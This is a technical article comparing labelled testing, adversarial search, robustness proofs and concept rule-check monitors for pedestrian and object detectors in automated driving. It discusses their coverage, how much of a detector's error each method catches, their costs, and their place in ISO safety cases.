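Testing, formal verification and rule checks catch different errors. Researchers report some form of "coverage" for all three, but the word has four meanings here, so a higher figure for one method doesn't mean it catches more errors.

### Four meanings of coverage

| Meaning | What the percentage counts | What 100% would leave open |
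|---|---|---|
| Inputs sampled | Listed conditions, such as night or rain, that appear in the test set | Conditions missing from the list, and rare cases within each condition |
| Neurons exercised | Neurons that exceed a threshold on at least one test input | Whether any output was right |
| Region proved | Test pictures for which a verifier proved that nearby pictures keep their class | Every picture outside those neighbourhoods |
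| Errors to which a rule applies | Wrong outputs that would break a rule if every concept reading were correct | Whether the probes detect the concepts and the alarm goes off |

In an invented example, a test set samples 90% of the listed conditions and activates 95% of a detector's neurons, a verifier proves robustness around 66% of the pictures, and the rules apply to 40% of the detector's errors. The rules have the lowest percentage but are not necessarily the weakest method, because only their figure is a share of errors. If the verifier succeeded only on pictures that the detector already handles correctly, its 66% includes none of the errors on the test set.

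The 40% depends on the detector as well as the rules. If it stands for 400 of 1,000 errors and developers fix 300 of those 400, the rules apply to only 100 of the remaining 700 errors. The share falls to 14%, although the detector has improved and the rules are the same.

A large dataset doesn't guarantee good coverage of inputs. Dario and colleagues started with 12,212 training images for their runway detector, but only 7,868, or 64%, met the conditions in which the aircraft was supposed to land. A system in use can also receive far more inputs than any test set contains. In 2020, Kang and colleagues wrote that Tesla's cars would record over 100 times as many images in a day as the largest image dataset contained.

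*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) argues that safety-critical systems need proofs because each test checks only one input. But a proof may not hold for the network once it is deployed. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes digit classifiers with a hidden component that reacts to rounding. One of them classified 98.11% of the test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The verifiers in the experiment did not cover every way such networks can run. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a component by accident, but an engineer who relies on a proof should still check that it applies to the arithmetic used by the computer that will run the network.

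### Six faults, method by method

The next table shows which of six faults each of four methods catches. E marks a verdict based on an experiment, and A marks one based on argument alone. "Altered inputs" includes both adversarial searches and metamorphic tests. Neuron coverage has no column because it doesn't classify outputs as right or wrong.

| Fault | Labelled test set | Altered inputs | Robustness proof | Concept rule check |
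|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed half-hidden pedestrian | Yes, if the set contains enough such people (E) | No, if the detector misses the person before and after the change (A) | No, it can only prove that the miss is stable (A) | Sometimes, if a probe detects a visible body part (E) |
| Class flipped by tiny noise | No, ordinary test pictures lack such noise (E) | Usually, if the search is thorough (E) | Yes, on networks that a verifier can handle (E) | Sometimes, but the noise can change the readings too (E) |
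| Reliance on a background shortcut | Only with pictures that separate object and background (E) | Yes, if the tester replaces the background (A) | No, a new background is outside the region (A) | Often not, because the rules can hold anyway (E) |
| Object type absent from training | No, if the test set comes from the same source (A) | No, small changes to known objects don't create a new type (A) | No, the new object is outside the region (A) | Perhaps, if it shares a part with a known type (A) |
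| Confident error that keeps every rule | Yes, if the set contains such a case (A) | Only if the change also changes the answer (A) | No, a stable error passes (A) | No, by definition (A) |
| Wrong label in the test set | No, the test counts a correct output as an error (A) | No, unless the test uses the label and someone inspects the failure (A) | No, the wrong label only produces a false counterexample (A) | Yes, if the label contradicts another label (E) |

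The experimental conclusions about the half-hidden pedestrian are based on the miss rates that Onyenweaku and colleagues measured and on the whole-picture monitor of Schwalbe and colleagues. The labelled test is more reliable, but it works only before the car is on the road. Developers can learn from it that the detector often misses hidden people, whereas a rule check could raise an alarm about a particular person behind a van while the car is driving.

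Rule checks have given mixed results in experiments with tiny noise. Hu and colleagues' monitor, built from concept comparisons, detected most pictures altered by some attacks. But Dankworth and colleagues' reversed rule attack made networks give wrong answers that still satisfied almost all the rules, so an attacker who knows the rules can avoid detection.

The conclusion about shortcuts also comes from Dankworth and colleagues' experiments, in which networks trained with the planted squares still satisfied most of the rules. The researchers leave open whether their method helps with more realistic shortcuts, such as recognizing a bird by its usual surroundings.

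The weakest row is for objects absent from training. A detector trained before electric scooters became common might miss a scooter and its rider. A reading for the concept "leg" could expose the missed rider, but nobody has tested checking rules about concepts on new object types. Out-of-distribution monitors are designed to detect unfamiliar objects, though they can miss them too. Testers can generate pictures of a new object from a description, as Mozumder and colleagues did for rare combinations, but someone has to think of the object first.

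A network could confidently draw a "person" box around a mannequin without breaking any rule. The mannequin has arms and legs, so the box satisfies both body-part rules, and a monitor for low confidence would not flag it either. Only information from outside the network, such as a human label or a thermal camera image, can expose the mistake.

Rules can find wrong labels, as Khan and colleagues showed with their driving dataset. Kang and colleagues also found mistakes in human labels using their assertions. But rules only catch a wrong label if it leads to a contradiction. If an annotator marks a cyclist as a pedestrian and gives a location that suits both, the rules will miss the mistake.

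The table omits concept-level errors that don't change the output, such as the missing octagon in the stop sign example. Of the four methods, only those that read concepts can reveal these errors.

### The share of errors that a rule check catches

A rule check catches an error for the right reason only if three conditions hold:

- **A rule applies.** The error would break at least one rule if every concept reading were correct.
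- **The probes read the concepts correctly.** A leg probe, for example, detects the visible leg.
- **The alarm passes its threshold.** With product logic, a leg reading of 0.6 and a person value of 0.2 give an alarm value of $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, so a threshold of 0.5 loses this error even though the probe found the leg.

Let $N$ be the number of errors, $N_{\text{rule}}$ the number to which a rule applies, $N_{\text{read}}$ the number of those with correct readings, and $N_{\text{alarm}}$ the number of those that pass the threshold. Then

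$$\frac{N_{\text{alarm}}}{N} = \underbrace{\frac{N_{\text{rule}}}{N}}_{a} \times \underbrace{\frac{N_{\text{read}}}{N_{\text{rule}}}}_{r} \times \underbrace{\frac{N_{\text{alarm}}}{N_{\text{read}}}}_{t}.$$

The intermediate counts cancel, so the equation is exact even if the three conditions aren't independent. But an engineer has to measure each share among the errors that met the previous condition. The table uses invented numbers for a detector with 1,000 errors.

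| Change | $a$ | $r$ | $t$ | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 180 |
| Lower threshold | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 228 |
| Better probes | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 240 |
| More rules | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 270 |
| Perfect probes and an alarm for every breach | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 400 |

The product cannot exceed the smallest share, so no improvement to the probes or the threshold can raise the number of errors caught above 400 in this example. Adding rules can, but the new rules may need concepts that are harder to read, which would lower $r$. Rules also overlap. If two rules each apply to 300 errors and 200 of those errors are common to both, the rules together apply to 400 errors, not 600.

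The easiest mistake is to take $r$ from a general test of the probe. Suppose the leg probe detects 60% of visible legs overall but only 30% of those on people the detector missed. Using the 30% figure lowers the starting point from 180 errors to 90. Ascárate and colleagues report separately how well their networks predict concepts and how well they detect broken rules, because the quality of the rule check depends on the concept predictions.

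Measured recall can be higher than the product because some alarms are right by accident. If a probe mistakes a tree trunk for a leg in a picture where the detector missed a person elsewhere, the alarm counts as correct. The recall of at least 0.98 that Schwalbe and colleagues report for EfficientDet D1 probably counts many such alarms, so we can't infer $a$, $r$ or $t$ for the leg rule from their results.

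The closest measurement of $a$ comes from a different kind of rule. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) studied Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that writes a short reason for its next manoeuvre and then plans a path. Their rule requires the path to carry out the manoeuvre stated in the reason. Checking this rule requires no probe because the reason is part of the output.

The researchers collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths from simulated drives and judged them by hand. A third of the reasons were unreliable, mostly because they mentioned something the camera images didn't support. Among the 100 pairs with reliable reasons, 26 paths contradicted the reason. Nine paths were unsafe, and the rule applied to the seven of these that contradicted their reasons. No improvement to the monitor could make it catch the other two. In a separate set of hand-picked hazardous scenes,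 the rule applied to 10 of 15 unsafe paths.

With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 40% to 97% for seven of nine and 38% to 88% for ten of fifteen. The result also applies only when the reason is reliable, which isn't guaranteed in a car. Reasons for following another vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. Errors in the reading may therefore be most common in the manoeuvres where a check would be most useful.

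Even if this monitor detected contradictions perfectly, 19 of the 26 it flagged among the 100 pairs would be false alarms about safe paths. The best automatic version had an F1 between 0.65 and 0.82 for detecting contradictions, depending on which language model judged them.

Lowering the threshold to raise $t$ also raises the false alarm rate. *TRIM* tests a monitor that uses a 3D detector's activations, without concept rules, to look for objects the detector missed. Its best version caught half of the misses with a false alarm rate of 24%. Catching 80% raised the false alarm rate to 50%, and catching 95% raised it to 76%. At 99%, every version had a false alarm rate above 91%, which is little better than raising an alarm every time.

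### Existing comparisons

No published study appears to have applied a rule check, a conventional test and a verifier to the same network and recorded which errors each one found. The University of Lübeck outline proposes part of such a comparison. It states that it was not yet known how well the method works beyond "a very small setup", on other networks, datasets and rules.

The student would compare small and large networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, and general photographs and driving scenes. The student would then measure how closely broken rules match wrong outputs, and how many false alarms there are for each real error. The student would also examine how well existing testing and verification techniques find the faults that remain in a network. The outline gives no results.

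Other studies compare methods of the same kind:

- Dankworth and colleagues compared a search for broken rules with PGD, but not by the number of different faults each found.
- Zimmermann and colleagues compared monitors for missed people, none of which checked a rule.
- Yu and colleagues compared three ways of checking a path against a written reason. Giving the judge information about the lanes raised F1 with all four language models they tried.
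- Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, compared a monitor made of fuzzy rules with other runtime monitors on driving data. They report a larger gain in safety without loss of availability.

Salvi and colleagues' rules describe driving conditions, not concepts inside the network. Their program uses a detector's past mistakes to learn the conditions in which the detector is reliable, for example clear weather on a city street by day with a certain picture contrast. Such a rule can show that the detector often fails in fog, but not which of two foggy pictures contains a person it missed. A probe's reading for legs could show that, if the probe still works in fog.

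Monitors at least have common measures. Dario and colleagues use three: safety gain for the dangerous pictures a monitor rejects, residual hazard for those it lets through, and availability cost for the safe pictures it rejects. These measures would suit a rule check at runtime, but not a proof, which rejects no pictures, or a test set, which is no longer in use when the car is on the road.

### Labels, access and computing time

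| Method | What people supply | Access to the network | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled test set | A label for every picture | Outputs | One pass per picture |
| Adversarial search with PGD | Labelled pictures and a limit on the change | Gradients | 40 to 2,000 steps per picture in the tests by Mądry and colleagues |
| Robustness proof | An exact specification | All weights | Up to 1,000 seconds per picture in the tests by Kaulen |
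| Concept rule check | Rules, examples of each concept, and labelled pictures for setting the threshold | Activations | One pass and a few operations on masks |
| Rules about outputs | Short programs | Outputs | Usually little |
| Monitor trained on past errors | Labels for tens of thousands of pictures | Activations | A pass through a second large network as well |

Access to the network may limit the choice of methods before cost does. A carmaker that buys a detector from a supplier may receive only the detector's outputs, which rules out probes, PGD and proofs unless the supplier runs them. The carmaker could still check rules about outputs and use the monitor of Salvi and colleagues, which needs only a record of where the detector failed.

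A rule check runs without labels, but setting it up and evaluating it still require some labelled data. Schwalbe and colleagues expect their method to need considerably less test data, but note that it shares the usual weakness of relying on data that may be unrepresentative. Ascárate and colleagues could train on constructed rule breaches, but they still needed real ones to test whether the training had worked.

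One measure of labelling effort is the average number of pictures or boxes a person must inspect to find one error. This is 1 divided by the base rate for random inspection, and 1 divided by the precision for alarms. Mask R-CNN detected people who weren't there at a base rate of 1.60%, so random inspection takes about 63 boxes per error. Inspecting the reverse body-part rule's alarms takes about 6, since the rule's precision was roughly 0.17 at its strictest useful setting.

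The gain is much smaller for missed people, because errors were common. With a base rate of 27.7% and a precision of about one half, an inspector looks at about 2 pictures to find each error, instead of 3.6. So a rule check saves the most labour when errors are rare, provided that its precision doesn't fall as fast as the base rate. Inspecting the alarms also finds only the kinds of error that break a rule.

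Zimmermann and colleagues suggest spreading out their monitor's computation by checking only every few frames of a video. At 30 frames per second, checking every tenth frame would still give three checks a second, but it would miss a failure that lasted only a few frames between checks. Kang and colleagues did not thoroughly test their assertions under real-time limits, so even the small amount of computation that output rules require needs measuring in a car.

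Each time engineers retrain the detector, they need new probes and a new threshold, although they can keep the written rules. Salvi and colleagues object to monitors of internal values partly for this reason, and they built their own monitor so that it can keep learning when the detector changes.

### Combining the methods in a safety case

A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 (2022), titled "Safety of the intended functionality" (*Toward a Harmonized Approach*, 2025), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example when a working detector is not good enough to find a pedestrian in low sun. Under ISO 21448, developers evaluate known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk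 is acceptable.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 adapts and extends the two older standards for machine learning. It covers safety requirements, data quality, protective measures in the system's design, testing and verification, and the evidence for the safety argument. It doesn't give details for particular methods such as deep neural networks, so an engineer has to justify the choice between a rule check, a test and a proof. The document has been due for revision since February 2026.

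The methods support different claims in a safety argument. Developers need a labelled random sample to support the claim that a detector misses fewer than a stated share of pedestrians in stated conditions. A proof can support the claim that small sensor noise doesn't change the network's answer. If the network is too large for a proof, developers can still use an adversarial search to look for counterexamples. Ranking pictures by how badly they break a rule is part of the search for unknown hazards under ISO 21448. A rule check at runtime can support the claim that the car detects some of the remaining failures, if engineers have measured how many it detects.

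*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes both test data coverage and runtime monitoring in its account of the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor based on formal specifications as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. Its log links each alarm to a safety goal and helps developers improve the network. If the specification contained the word "leg", test results would still be needed to support the claim that the probe detects legs, because a proof that the monitor evaluates its formula correctly would not establish this.

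Rule checks and labelled tests can also share data, as long as developers don't label only the alarms. Suppose a rule check raises an alarm on 10,000 of 100,000 pictures. Developers label 200 random pictures with an alarm and find 60 errors, then label 200 random pictures without one and find 4. With these invented numbers, the estimated error rate is

$$0.1 \times \frac{60}{200} + 0.9 \times \frac{4}{200} = 0.030 + 0.018 = 4.8\%.$$

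The alarms account for 3.0 of the 4.8 percentage points, so the rule check catches about 63% of the errors. Labelling only the alarms would have suggested an error rate of 30% and given no information about the errors the check misses. The 63% is a rough estimate, because four errors in 200 pictures are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 5%. The share caught could therefore be from about 40% to 86%.

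Developers may also want several kinds of monitor. Dario and colleagues conclude that no single kind covers all three of these problems: inputs outside the planned conditions, inputs within them that are unlike the training data, and familiar inputs on which the network fails anyway. In their design, monitors for the conditions and the input data run before the network, and a monitor for the network's own values runs after it, where a concept rule check would also fit. But the false alarms from several monitors add up, as they did in the runway experiment.

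A proof can sometimes start from test results. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) replaces the perception network with a table of probabilities for its outputs in each situation, because realistic sensors are hard to model and verifiers can handle only networks of modest size. Labelled tests could supply the probabilities, for example a 3% chance of missing a pedestrian 20 metres away. The verifier would then calculate how likely the car is to reach a dangerous state.

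The probability that a detector misses a pedestrian in three successive frames depends on how its errors are related over time. If the misses were independent, at 3% per frame, the probability would be $0.03^3$, or about 1 in 37,000. If the same van hides the pedestrian in every frame, it could be close to 3%. A rule check has the same problem, because a leg probe that fails in one frame will often fail in the next.

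Developers still need to relate these figures to the risk of the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the vehicle's acceptable risk into error limits for its AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves in some conditions but hand control back to a driver. Without such a limit, developers can measure that a rule check catches 18% of misses, reducing unnoticed ones from, say, 2% to 1.64%, but they can't tell whether 1.64% is low enough.
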